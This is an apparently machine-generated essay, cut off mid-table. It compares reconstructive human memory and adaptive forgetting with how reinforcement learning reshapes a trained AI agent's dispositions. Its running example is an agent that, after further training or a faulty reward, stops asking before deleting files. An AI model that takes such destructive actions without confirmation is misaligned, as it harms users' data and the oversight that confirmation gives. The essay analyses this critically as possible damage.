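# Reconstructive human memory as an analogy for forgetting and adaptation in trained AI agents

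## Two pictures of memory and what training leaves in an agent

Reconstructive memory is the view that people remember a past event by rebuilding it, partly from traces of the event and partly from general knowledge. Several researchers add that forgetting, which would be a defect in a filing system, often helps people. Developers usually train an AI agent in stages, and a later stage can weaken behaviors the agent learned earlier. For instance, an agent that learned to ask before deleting files may ask less often after further training on finishing tasks quickly. If human memory rebuilds events instead of storing them, and benefits from forgetting, should we view the agent's loss as healthy adaptation or as damage?

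"Memory", "forgetting" and "adaptive" each have several meanings, and the comparison between human memory and trained AI agents can seem stronger than it is if a word changes meaning partway through.

### Records and reconstructions

Suppose a woman tries to recall a birthday dinner from two years ago. On the archival picture of memory, the evening left a separate record, and she remembers it by finding that record and reading it back. On the reconstructive picture, the evening left only partial traces, in her case of a friend's laugh and the taste of a sauce. A trace is anything an experience leaves in a brain or network that can affect later recall or behaviour. She fills in the rest from a schema, which is organised general knowledge, here of how a restaurant visit usually goes. So she "remembers" the waiter handing out menus, although the host had ordered for everyone in advance.

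The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) traces the archival picture to Plato, who compared memory to a wax tablet, and also finds it in Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century experiments on lists of nonsense syllables. The reconstructive picture owes most to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's 1932 work and now dominates psychology. Moderate versions of the two are probably compatible, since reconstruction needs stored material and the archival picture can allow that people fill gaps. The extreme versions are harder to reconcile, because some philosophers hold that a genuine memory can contain nothing absent from the original experience, while others hold that it need not contain anything from that experience.

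A reconstructed memory is not necessarily wrong. The same entry distinguishes a memory's truth, which is whether it matches the event, from its authenticity, which is whether it matches the person's experience of the event. People who have seen part of a scene often remember a little more of it than was in view. Such a memory is inauthentic but may well be true. Evidence that someone reconstructs the past therefore doesn't establish whether doing so helps or harms them.

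Theorists also disagree about what memory traces are. On the local view, each event leaves its own trace. On the distributed view, which has gradually become dominant, an experience only adjusts the strengths of connections in a network, and many experiences adjust the same connections. This view resembles an artificial neural network because theorists took it from work on artificial networks in the 1980s. Some of the resemblance between human memory and machine learning therefore exists because theorists modeled memory on these networks, and it should not count as independent evidence that the two work alike.

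### Habits, skills and values

The memory of the birthday dinner is episodic, meaning that it is a memory of a particular event. Much of what experience leaves in a person is not episodic. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) divides long-term memory into declarative memory, which people can consciously recall, and nondeclarative forms, including habits, skills and simple conditioning. Different brain systems support these kinds of memory. A person can keep a disposition, or tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, after forgetting how it arose.

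Patients with amnesia can learn a habit without consciously remembering the training. Hopkin (2005), in *Humans learn without explicit thought*, describes work by Larry Squire's group at the University of California, San Diego, with two people who had severe damage to the medial temporal lobe, a region that conscious memory depends on. The researchers showed them eight pairs of objects and designated one object in each pair as correct. The patients remembered neither the objects nor the task at the start of each session, but over several weeks they reached success rates of 85% and 92.5%. One of them asked, "How am I doing this?" The habit was rigid, however, and the patients could not sort the correct objects from the others when the researchers laid them all out together.

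Preferences are closer to values than choosing the right object is, but the evidence on them is less settled. People typically come to like what they chose a little more and what they rejected a little less. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) asked twelve amnesic patients and twelve controls to rank fifteen art prints, choose between two pairs of them, and rank the prints again. The gap between chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 ranks among the patients and 1.98 among the controls, with no significant difference between the groups. When asked which prints they had chosen, the controls were right about 91% of the critical prints they recognised, and the patients about 44%, which is no better than guessing. The patients' preferences had apparently changed because of choices they could not remember.

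According to the Paris Brain Institute's *Cognitive dissonance*, methodological problems have since made findings like this one unclear, and in 2017 Mariam Chammat, Lionel Naccache and colleagues reported a close relationship between such preference changes and memory of one's past actions. It seems safe to conclude that habits can survive without recollection, but it is more doubtful whether preferences can, let alone values.

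### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent is usually a neural network, which has adjustable numbers called weights. Together the weights determine the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. Training changes the weights by repeating a short cycle.

1. The agent meets a situation and picks an action according to its current probabilities.
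2. The environment, or a scoring program, returns a number, the reward.
3. The training algorithm shifts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become likelier in that situation and badly rewarded ones less likely.

A toy agent makes the last step concrete. It faces one situation, can go left or right, and has one weight for each action. Both weights start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. (The probability of going left is e^L / (e^L + e^R), where L and R are the two weights.) A standard update adds to the chosen action's weight the quantity

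learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the chosen action)

and subtracts the same quantity from the other weight. Let the learning rate be 1. The agent goes left and receives a reward of 1. The left weight rises to 0.5, the right weight falls to −0.5, and the probability of going left climbs to about 73%.

Suppose the agent had instead gone right and received a penalty, a reward of −1. Its two weights would still be 0.5 and −0.5. Nobody who inspects the agent afterwards can tell which episode took place, because the weights contain only a tendency to go left.

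Large networks can sometimes reproduce material that appeared often in training, but like the toy agent, they hold no list of training episodes. Some algorithms keep a buffer of recent episodes during training, but the finished policy does not include it. A trained policy therefore has no record of its own past to look up unless its developers give it a separate store. In a large network, unlike in the toy agent, the same weights contribute to behaviour in many situations. An update that improves the agent's behaviour in one situation can change its behaviour in others, including some that it used to handle well and no longer practises.

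Recent surveys of language-model agents distinguish weights from stores in similar ways. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) separates knowledge in the weights, text in the model's context window (the text it is currently processing), and an external store that the model can search. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts visible, editable units of stored text with information held directly in the model's parameters, which include its weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out that changes to the weights can last across sessions and alter future behaviour, but are often less transparent and harder to edit safely. According to *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), they are also harder to trace to specific observations. The same survey describes a system called MemVerse, which periodically moves selected knowledge from an explicit store into a model's weights.

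An agent's external store thus corresponds more closely to episodic memory, and its weights to habit. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) cites studies in which the use of information in a model's parameters depended on the task and format of the original learning. This resembles the patients' rigidity, but we would not put much weight on the parallel without evidence of a common cause. The broader mapping matters more, because most research on reconstructive memory concerns the recall of events, and its findings do not automatically apply to a change of habit, such as when an agent stops asking before it deletes files.

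### Three changes that go by the name of forgetting

A man who always took the 8:15 bus no longer goes to the stop. He may have lost every trace of the timetable, which is erasure. He may still have the trace but be unable to recall it until he sees the bus, which is inaccessibility. Or he may have learned that the company cancelled the service, which is justified revision. Only erasure and inaccessibility are forgetting in the strict sense, the loss of something previously learned. A man who learned of the cancellation has lost nothing and can probably still recite the old timetable.

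Behaviour alone often cannot show whether a forgotten memory is unavailable, because its trace has degraded, or merely inaccessible. *Engram neurons* (Guskjolen and Cembrowski, 2023), a review of the brain cells that carry particular memories, defines forgetting as an animal's failure to express in its behaviour a memory that it could express before. The experiments reviewed, mostly on rodents, provide some evidence for inaccessibility. When researchers artificially reactivated neurons that had been active during learning, the animals showed at least partial recall even without the usual cues.

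Researchers disagree about how much ordinary human forgetting is erasure. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* presents evidence that stored memories degrade, but notes that the question is hard to settle because researchers infer forgetting only after an attempt at recall has failed. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* supports the opposite view, that the memory trace endures while access to it rises and falls, so a reminder or brief retraining can restore what seemed lost. It suggests that connections between nerve cells may preserve the memory after the changes in their strength that make recall possible have faded.

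Brief retraining is also a usable test for machines. If an agent relearns an old behaviour much faster than a comparable agent that never had it, some of the old training probably survived. Developers can also save a copy of the weights and reload it, which is not possible with a brain. Reloading restores the earlier agent, but it doesn't show whether the later agent still carried the old disposition.

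The man's change of habit is justified by a fact about the bus. An agent's policy changes because the reward favoured other actions, and whether that is a good reason depends on whether the reward measured the right thing. If a faulty scoring program rewards deleting files without asking, the agent will stop asking, even though nothing about the files or their owner's wishes justifies the change.

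### Better by what measure

Guskjolen and Cembrowski call forgetting adaptive and credit it with benefits to later memory, decision making, emotional regulation and mental health. These are already several yardsticks, and a change can do well on one and badly on another. Adaptive forgetting, if the phrase is to have definite content, is forgetting that leaves the learner better off than retention would have, by a stated measure. Four measures are the main candidates:

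- evolutionary fitness, or how far a trait helps an organism to survive and reproduce
- a person's own aims
- reward, the number that training pushes upward
- the developer's intent, meaning what the people who built the agent wanted it to do

The first two measures apply to people and can conflict. A fear that kept someone's ancestors alive may wreck that person's career. Reward and the developer's intent apply to agents, and they conflict whenever the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wanted. Reward is also too easy a measure to satisfy, because training selects changes for raising it. We would usually expect an agent to score higher after losing a disposition, and the higher score doesn't show that the loss contributed, since the disposition may have worn away as a side effect of some other improvement.

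Four questions help to keep human and machine cases comparable:

1. What did the learner retain?
2. What changed it?
3. By what measure was the change an improvement?
4. Can the old state return?

In the experiment with art prints, the patients' choice apparently changed their preference, and they kept the new preference without remembering the choice. The experimenters did not measure whether the change made anyone better off or try to restore the old ranking. Such gaps are common, and they limit what a case can contribute to the comparison.

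### When an analogy supports a prediction

Even a long list of similarities between brains and agents would not show that forgetting helps agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a deliberately absurd example from Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to gather, because the shared properties do not explain why swans do.

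The philosopher of science Mary Hesse held that an analogy supports a prediction only if the known similarities are causally linked to the predicted one and no essential difference stands in the way. An analogy to flowing fluid helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction, but Hesse thought it became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. Her causal condition may be too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and predicted, without a causal account, that pointed metal would attract lightning too. But he offered the list as a reason to run the experiment. Paul Bartha's more recent version requires a clear connection in the familiar case, of whatever kind suits the subject, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one.

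Guskjolen and Cembrowski offer a possible explanation of how forgetting benefits people. In their account, memories are useful as models of the future, so a memory that no longer helps to predict the future is best forgotten, and the brain has regulated processes that promote forgetting, including the removal of connections between cells. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no obvious equivalent. Its updates follow the reward on the current tasks, and no step checks whether a disposition they weaken would have been useful later. Brains and networks more plausibly share a mechanism in which the changes that store something new can degrade what the same connections already held. That mechanism supports the prediction that agents will forget, but not that they will benefit from forgetting.

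## People retelling a story from memory

Frederic Bartlett got much of his evidence for reconstruction by asking people in Cambridge to read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and later write it out from memory. In the tale, two young men go down to a river to hunt seals and meet five warriors in a canoe. One of the young men joins the warriors in a battle upriver, where he hears that he is wounded but does not feel sick, and he decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone about the fight. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

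Bartlett wanted to see what educated people would do with a story that had no obvious rational order to them. The text had changed before they saw it. According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, the anthropologist Franz Boas recorded the tale from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet and smoothed the English translation. Bartlett then cut phrases that his British participants might have found distasteful.

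### What dropped out and what became familiar

In the method of repeated reproduction, each of twenty participants read the story twice, wrote it out about 15 minutes later, and wrote it out again at increasingly long intervals, in one case after ten years. In *Experiments on Remembering* (reissued in 1995), Bartlett warns that frequent retelling soon fixes a story's form, while long gaps may let it go on changing almost indefinitely.

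The largest changes came in the first retelling, which set the order and shape of the later ones. After that, the story grew shorter and more ordinary. Seal hunting became fishing, and by the second retelling more than half of the participants had changed the canoes to boats. Participants got the place names wrong and later left them out, and many dropped the young man's excuse that he had no arrows. One participant could not understand how someone could be wounded and feel nothing, and so decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces a retelling from 20 hours after reading, in which the ghosts are the enemy. In the original story, they are the warriors whom the young man joined.

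People retelling a story gave its strange elements explanations from their own world, often without noticing, until those elements no longer puzzled them. Bartlett called this rationalisation. Sometimes a participant first gave the explanation in comments on the story, and it replaced the original element only in the next written version.

Bartlett also used serial reproduction, in which each person reads and retells the previous person's version. In one chain, the "something black" became a black thing that rushed from the man's mouth, then a soul that "fled black from his mouth", then a soul without a colour, and then a spirit that left the world. In the final version, the man simply died.

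When a story passes from person to person, the retellings combine the errors of many people, so they are a poor guide to how far one person's memory drifts. *Bartlett revisited* reports a direct comparison using lists of words. Correct recall stayed constant when the same person repeated a list, but declined markedly when people passed it from one to another.

### Later tests

Bartlett printed sample retellings and almost no statistics, so later psychologists wondered whether his participants had been remembering at all or just embellishing. In 1967 Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson told people to write down only what they were sure of, and found few errors. But as Wagoner points out, their participants retold the story immediately, and the researchers did not count changes such as replacing "canoes" with "boats" as errors.

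Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, kept closer to the original procedure and tested people after 15 minutes, a week and, where they could still reach them, six months. Participants recalled less as time passed and distorted a growing proportion of what they did recall. Strict instructions seemed to affect the first retelling but made no difference a week later. The study seems to confirm Bartlett's basic finding, at least for this story.

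A more recent experiment gives a better idea of what the distortions are. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, played the story twice to 114 Harvard students and divided it into 42 propositions, or small units of content, for scoring. The students all wrote it out 12 hours later, after either a night's sleep or a day awake. Half had also practised by writing it out 15 minutes after hearing it. The students who slept produced an average of 29.3 propositions, correct or not, and those who stayed awake produced 26.4.

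Students who had either slept or practised recalled the story more accurately than students who had done neither. But they also made more inferences, adding details that the story implies but doesn't state, such as one of the young men climbing into the canoe. A person can therefore remember more of a story and also distort it more by adding to it.

If schemas guide recall, stories that fit them should change less. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026), in *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, tested this by having people retell stories on five consecutive days. All the stories became more stable with retelling. But retellings of a new story with a plot like Cinderella's were more stable, and more alike from one person to the next, than retellings of an equally coherent story with an unfamiliar plot.

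### Remembering a word that nobody said

A plain list of words can also produce false memories, although Bartlett avoided simple materials because he thought they encouraged rote repetition. The usual method is the DRM procedure, named after James Deese, who published it in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived it.

In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) tested 36 students at Rice University with six lists of twelve words. The words on each list were strongly associated with one word that the list left out. One list included table, sit, legs and seat, but not chair. The students were told not to guess, and after each list they wrote down the words they remembered. They recalled 65% of the words on the lists and 40% of the missing words. They wrote down other wrong words for only 14% of the lists, so they weren't guessing wildly.

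The students then took a recognition test, in which they judged whether words had been on the lists. They accepted 86% of the words they had heard, 84% of the missing words and 2% of unrelated words. They said they were sure that more than half of the missing words had been on the lists. False recall rose to 55% in a second experiment with a larger set of lists.

### Recall as lossy compression

One possible explanation for such errors is that they result from saving space. Nagy, Orban and Wu, in *Interplay of episodic and semantic memory arises from adaptive compression*, compare memory to a streaming video service that discards detail to fit a slow connection. This is lossy compression, in which the original cannot be fully recovered. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematical theory of lossy compression, relates how much information a trace keeps (the rate) to how much the reconstruction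 differs from the original (the distortion). A lower rate generally means more distortion, but knowledge of what is typical reduces the distortion at a given rate. If restaurants nearly always have menus, a memory of a restaurant dinner need not include the menu.

The resulting errors tend to make what people remember more typical. In one experiment, most people mistook altered versions of familiar images for the originals, such as the Monopoly mascot with a monocle, even when the correct version was shown alongside.

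A worked example shows how a biased memory can also be the more accurate one. A woman tries to recall the height of a man she met once. Men in her town average 170 cm, with a variance of 100 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). This is her schema. Her trace of the man gives 180 cm, but it is noisy. Its errors average out to zero and also have a variance of 100. If heights and errors both follow bell curves, her best estimate is

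recall = average height + w × (trace − average height)

where w, the weight on the trace, is the variance of heights divided by the sum of the two variances. Here w is 100 / (100 + 100), or one half, so she should recall 175 cm.

The expected squared error of this estimate is the product of the two variances divided by their sum, or 100 × 100 / 200 = 50. If she had read the trace back unchanged, it would have been 100.

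If the trace fades until its variance is 300 but still gives 180 cm, its weight falls to one quarter and the best recall is 172.5 cm. The expected squared error is 75, compared with 300 for the trace alone.

| Way of recalling the height | Expected squared error, fresh trace | Expected squared error, faded trace |
|---|---|---|
| Read back the trace | 100 | 300 |
| Give the average height | 100 | 100 |
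| Combine the two | 50 | 75 |

Although the combined estimate is biased towards the average height, across many people it is more accurate than either the trace or the schema alone. But if the man is really 190 cm tall, her reconstruction from the fresh trace will average 180 cm, and its expected squared error will be 125, compared with 100 for the trace alone. In general, a schema makes memory more accurate for typical cases and less accurate for unusual ones.

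Fading made recall worse in this example. It raised the error of the best possible recall from 50 to 75, though the schema limited the harm. Combining the schema with the trace helped even before the trace had faded, so the benefit didn't depend on forgetting. An argument that forgetting is beneficial would need to count something the example leaves out, such as the resources needed to keep a precise trace, or a change in the world that makes the old trace misleading.

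The compression account also has trouble explaining memory for surprising details. The standard theory assumes that the learner already knows what is typical and that this never changes, so a surprising detail looks like noise and should be forgotten first. But people tend to remember such details rather well, as Nagy and colleagues acknowledge.

Nagy and colleagues give the example of someone learning to make coffee in a stovetop pot. She notes the beans and the grind, ignores the water temperature, and finds a recipe that works. One day the coffee tastes terrible because the water was too cold at the start. If she has kept only a summary of what seemed relevant, she can't discover that temperature mattered. She also couldn't have tracked the evidence for every possible theory, since even four variables allow 543 causal structures, and five allow more than 29,000. Nagy and colleagues therefore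 suggest that episodic memory keeps surprising events in a fairly raw form in case the schema is wrong.

Bartlett's results fit this only in part. His participants often dropped or explained away strange parts of the story, but in his experiments with pictures, people tended to preserve trivial and disconnected details. This makes it hard to predict which strange details will survive. Artificial networks can show the simpler effect, in which errors build on earlier errors. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a language model that distorted Bartlett's story further after training on its own reconstruction.

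### What makes it a memory

A student who recalls "chair" has a vivid and confident impression of something that did not happen. It is unclear whether she is remembering badly or imagining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the difference between remembering an event and imagining it as a core problem for any theory of episodic memory.

The classic account of remembering is the causal theory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher put forward in 1966. On their view, a person remembers an event if she experienced it, she now represents it accurately enough, and the experience caused the representation through a trace it left in her. Their best-known example is a painter who sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard and produces an accurate picture of one he saw as a child. He is remembering, although he doesn't know it. A man who knows about a childhood trip only because his parents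 told him later does not remember it in this sense. The theory allows people to fill gaps, as long as the event has contributed something through a trace.

Other philosophers think the experimental evidence calls for a bigger change. Felipe De Brigard holds that episodic memory is part of a larger system for hypothetical thinking, which also lets people consider what might have happened or may still happen. Bensusan, in *Cuando el recuerdo se engaña*, summarises this view as the claim that remembering and misremembering serve a similar cognitive function. An error like "chair" would then be a normal product of a system whose main purpose is not to keep records.

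Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory goes further and treats remembering as imagining an event from one's personal past through a reliable process, which need not draw on any information retained from that event. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (2016) classifies memory errors accordingly, by whether the representation is accurate, whether the process is reliable and whether the process is internal to the person. Under this classification, a student who recalls "chair" has used a generally reliable process that happened to give a wrong result. In confabulation, where someone invents a past event, the process is unreliable.

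Sarah Robins argues that misremembering, as in the DRM error, requires both retained items from a particular event and a constructive process of retrieval. If memory only kept and returned items, it could not return "chair", because the word was never on the list. But if memory kept only general knowledge, it would be hard to explain why students falsely recall "chair" after this particular list. They make the mistake because they have retained something of the list. Robins therefore proposes a hybrid theory that combines the archival and constructive accounts.

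The experimental results support Robins on the narrow point. The students recalled most of the words they had heard and rarely accepted unrelated words, so information from the lists was clearly affecting their answers. Simulation theorists can agree, though, since they claim only that remembering does not *require* retained information. The remaining dispute is about unusual cases in which someone reliably builds an accurate picture of an event without retaining any information from it. Word-list experiments can't settle whether that counts as remembering.

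### Many memories in one set of connections

These arguments depend on what a memory trace is. In the distributed view, many experiences adjust the same connections, as in the network models James McClelland and David Rumelhart developed in the 1980s.

A toy network has one unit for each feature of an evening, and whenever two features occur together, the connection between them strengthens by 1. Its first dinner has a restaurant, candles and a friend's laugh, and its second has a restaurant, candles and rain. The connection between "restaurant" and "candles" now has a strength of 2, and the connections from each of these to "laugh" and to "rain" have a strength of 1. If we activate "restaurant", the strongest response is therefore "candles". The same happens if we use "restaurant" to recall a third dinner that had no candles. The overlap between the earlier dinners acts as a schema, though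 the network has no separate one.

The model makes reconstruction look natural, but the likeness it suggests between human memory and artificial networks is partly built in.

Robins objects that distributed traces do not fit the causal theory, which requires a causal line from one event, through the trace of that event, to one act of remembering. In the toy network, both dinners contributed to the strength of 2, and no part of the network is the trace of the first dinner alone. If the network "recalls" candles, its connections do not determine which dinner the candles came from. Someone who accepts distributed traces would therefore seem to need another account of how remembering differs from imagining.

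One possible reply is that shared connections can still carry information about a single event, and we think they can. If we activate "laugh", the network responds with "restaurant" and "candles" but not directly with "rain", so something specific to the first dinner has survived. This doesn't fully answer Robins, because some of the strength of "candles" still comes from the second dinner.

### How often recall is right

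Experiments on memory errors usually use materials that make errors likely, so they are not good evidence of how often people misremember in ordinary life. In *The Truth Is Out There* (2020), Diamond, Armson and Levine tested younger and older adults on real events that the researchers could check. The events were a respiratory mask fitting and an audio-guided art tour, according to TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory*. Participants described them in their own words between two days and two years later, and 93% to 95% of the details they gave were correct, regardless of age or delay. Memory scientists and other academics had expected much lower figures.

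The Association for Psychological Science reports that the participants recalled at best about 25% of the experience. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) distinguish the amount a person recalls from the accuracy of what they recall.

The same distinction makes the DRM results look less dramatic. On an average list, Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down about 7.8 of the twelve words, the missing word 0.4 times, and perhaps 0.14 other wrong words, so more than 90% of the words they wrote down were correct. The experiment shows only that confident memories can be false, not that most of them are.

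Diamond cautions that the evidence of high accuracy applies to fairly clean conditions, without misinformation, leading questions or other events that are easy to confuse with the one in question. A witness to a crime may have none of these advantages. Accuracy can also fall with time. Three days after the verdict in the O. J. Simpson murder trial, students described to researchers how they had heard the news. *Memory Distortions Develop Over Time* reports that 50% of recollections were highly accurate after 15 months, but only 29% after 32 months. Koriat and colleagues also note that in DRM experiments, false recall can persist or grow while correct recall declines.

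These findings can all be true. People who choose what to report may leave out what they are unsure of, which keeps their accuracy high even as they forget. People asked how they heard a piece of news have to give a particular answer. The Simpson researchers also scored whole recollections, which can fall short of high accuracy even if most of their details are right.

Bartlett was less consistent in calling memory unreliable than his reputation suggests. He wrote that remembering is "hardly ever really exact" and that it is not at all important that it should be. But Ost and Costall point out in *Misremembering Bartlett* that he also described a Swazi herdsman who could recall the exact details of cattle transactions, and that he later denied having implied that literal recall was impossible. They suggest that he simplified his own findings when he summarised them, and that textbooks have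 repeated the simplified version since. In their reading, his theory allows for accurate recall, particularly of material that fits a well-developed schema.

Constructive remembering can correct errors. Wagoner describes an experiment in which pairs of people recalled "The War of the Ghosts" together. One participant said that two men were hunting, and his partner objected that they were looking for seals. The first participant then said that they were hunting seals, which matches the story. The pair arrived at the full detail by making suggestions and rejecting them.

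### Whether the retellers forgot

Bartlett's participants kept the outline of the story and some of its details. Time, their earlier retellings and their knowledge of ordinary life changed the rest. Their versions were easier to understand but less faithful to the text, and nobody measured whether the participants benefited from the changes. The height example suggests only that filling gaps from general knowledge can be the best way to use a poor memory trace.

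People could sometimes recall details they had left out of an earlier retelling. Roediger and McDermott cite earlier work in which recall of prose, including "The War of the Ghosts", improved over repeated tests when the delays were short. One of Bartlett's participants recalled two of the story's proper names after ten years. At least some of the omitted material was therefore inaccessible rather than erased. But once people had constructed their own version, hearing the original again did not easily correct it. In 1955 the psychologist Harry Kay reread a story to people after each attempt to reproduce it, over six sessions, and their later versions remained very close to their first. Retelling may also alter the stored memory itself, through a process that neuroscientists call reconsolidation.

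Reconstruction and forgetting are therefore separate. A person can reconstruct an event while the memory trace is still good, as in the first half of the height example, or forget it entirely and reconstruct nothing. Showing that an agent's memory is reconstructive would not show that the agent has forgotten anything, much less that forgetting helped it.

The retellings also concern memory of events, whereas the agent that stops asking before it deletes files has lost a disposition. In Bartlett's experiments, the participants' general knowledge stayed roughly constant, and their memory of one story changed to fit it. Later training changes an agent's weights, which hold both its general knowledge and its dispositions. The closer human parallel would be a change in what people consider normal, such as coming to expect ghosts in canoes, but Bartlett did not try to produce such a change.

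## Forgetting in brains and in learners that track a changing world

Unlike the man's height in the height example, most things we remember change. Richards and Frankland (2017) argue in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* that this makes forgetting as important as remembering. In their view, memory exists to guide decisions, and an exact record of the past can make decisions worse.

### Outdated memories and overly exact ones

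Richards and Frankland give two reasons why forgetting might help. One is that old information goes out of date. When a favourite restaurant moves, someone with a strong memory of the old address may keep going there. The other is that forgetting may reduce overfitting, which means matching past cases so closely that one predicts new cases badly. Someone who memorised the markings on every football she had seen would be less prepared for a new ball than someone who remembered only that footballs have pentagons and hexagons. Engineers often limit overfitting in neural networks with weight decay, which slightly weakens connections during training. Richards and Frankland suggest that brains do something similar when they weaken connections.

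They describe several processes that weaken or replace connections in animals:

- **Removing receptors.** Learning adds receptors to some connections between nerve cells, which then respond more strongly. Rats that received a mild shock in a dark compartment avoided it an hour later but not a day later. When researchers blocked the removal of these receptors, the rats still avoided it the next day.
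- **Shrinking connections.** A protein called Rac1 helps to shrink the tiny spines on which many connections sit. Mice normally recognised an object one day after seeing it but not three days after. Mice with less Rac1 activity still recognised it after five days.
- **Adding neurons.** The hippocampus, a region important for memories of events, adds new neurons in adult rodents, and these compete with older ones for connections. Mice that had a running wheel for six weeks after training produced new neurons at twice the usual rate, and their memory of a place where they had received shocks weakened.

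The best evidence that such forgetting helps comes from reversal experiments, in which the right answer changes. Researchers trained flies to associate one of two odours with a shock, then swapped the odours. Flies with inhibited Rac forgot the original lesson slowly and were worse at learning the new one, while flies with extra Rac activity forgot quickly and learned the new one better. In another experiment, researchers trained mice to find a platform in a pool, then moved it to the opposite side. Mice that had grown extra neurons after the first lesson found the new position more efficiently.

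To check whether those mice were simply better learners, the researchers taught mice to pair odours with places. Extra neurons helped when the new pairs contradicted the old ones, but not when the odours and places were all new, so forgetting seems to have helped by removing a conflict. But the researchers designed these tasks so that the old answer would be wrong. If they had moved the platform back to its first position, the forgetful mice might well have done worse. Whether fast forgetting helps an animal over its lifetime depends on how often earlier conditions return.

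The evidence on overfitting is weaker. Rats that receive a shock in one room at first fear only that room, but weeks later they fear a different room too. Blocking receptor removal prevents this spread. Richards and Frankland interpret the spread as useful generalisation, because it lets an animal recognise danger in new places. But a rat that can no longer tell a dangerous room from a harmless one would behave the same way.

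### Recovering a forgotten object

Later experiments on mice tested whether forgotten memories were gone or only inaccessible. Mice prefer to explore new objects, so a mouse that remembers two objects will spend more time on a new one that replaces either of them. The researchers scored this preference as the time spent on the new object minus the time spent on the familiar one, divided by the total, with zero meaning no preference. Mice preferred the new object a day after learning but not two weeks after.

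During the learning session, the researchers labelled the active neurons in part of the hippocampus with a light-sensitive protein. Two weeks later, just before the test, they stimulated these neurons with light for three minutes. The eight stimulated mice preferred the new object, but the eleven unstimulated mice did not. The labelled neurons had evidently retained part of the memory that the mice no longer used.

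A natural reminder also worked. Mice remembered the original objects if they spent five minutes with them an hour before the test. Five minutes was too short for untrained mice to form a memory that lasted an hour, so the reminder probably revived the old memory instead of creating a new one.

| What the researchers did | Difference in score from comparison mice (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Stimulated the labelled neurons before the test | +0.17 (0.002 to 0.34) |
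| Gave a five-minute reminder | +0.37 (0.19 to 0.54) |
| Inhibited Rac1 after learning | +0.31 (0.12 to 0.49) |
| Housed the mice with toys and other objects | +0.22 (0.05 to 0.38) |
| Returned the mice repeatedly to the empty training box | −0.31 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Activated Rac1 after learning | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.10) |

The groups were small, with five to twelve mice each, and the estimated effect of light stimulation was only just distinguishable from zero. But the results of the different interventions are fairly consistent with each other. Visits to the empty box sped up forgetting, much as a rat gradually stops fearing a tone that no longer comes with a shock. When the researchers silenced the labelled neurons during those visits, the mice kept the memory. The visits therefore seem to have changed the original memory, and only because it was active at the time.

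The effect of the empty box has another possible explanation. Mice that had visited the box explored both objects more than the comparison mice did, so they may have remembered the familiar object and found it interesting again after its long absence.

The result for housing also complicates Richards and Frankland's account. Mice that lived with toys and mice that had running wheels both grew more new neurons, but the mice with toys forgot more slowly and the mice with wheels forgot faster. Timing may explain the difference, since one group got toys three weeks before training and the other got wheels after it. The toys may also have reminded the mice of the objects.

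The researchers explained their results with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of learning from surprise:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (what happened − old strength)

"What happened" is 1 if the objects are present and 0 if they are absent. For mice in ordinary cages, the estimated learning rate for absences was 0.07, so each time a mouse expected an object and did not find one, the memory lost about 7% of its remaining strength. The researchers chose these rates to fit the data, so the fit shows only that forgetting could be a kind of learning from absence. If it is, the mice in the empty box were updating what they expected, like the man who learned that his bus had been cancelled, rather than simply losing information. Nobody measured whether this forgetting benefited the mice.

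### How quickly to discount old evidence

In 1991 the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler asked how quickly information stops being useful. They studied how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines and in speech to young children, and how often the same people emailed Anderson. The longer a word or sender had been absent, the less likely it was to appear on a given day. This probability fell steeply at first and then more slowly, and human forgetting follows a similar curve. Anderson and Schooler concluded that memory keeps information available roughly according to the odds that a person will need it.

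Information can also become less useful because it is no longer accurate. For a simple case, there is an exact rule for how much to discount it. Suppose a woman wants to predict how long her drive to work will take. The typical time drifts from day to day as traffic patterns change, and q is the variance of each day's drift. Any single drive also differs from the typical time by chance, with variance r. If drift and chance both follow bell curves, her best method is to update a running estimate:

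new estimate = old estimate + K × (today's time − old estimate)

This has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but K, the weight on new data, now follows from the situation. Let P be the variance of her error just before today's drive. Combining the old estimate with today's time reduces this variance to P × r / (P + r), as in the height example. Overnight drift then adds q. After enough days the two effects balance, so that

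P = P × r / (P + r) + q

and solving for P gives

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2, with K = P / (P + r).

At each step an old observation keeps a share 1 − K of its influence. With r set to 1, the results are:

| Drift per step (q) | Error variance before new data (P) | Weight on new data (K) | Steps for an old observation's influence to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no discounting |
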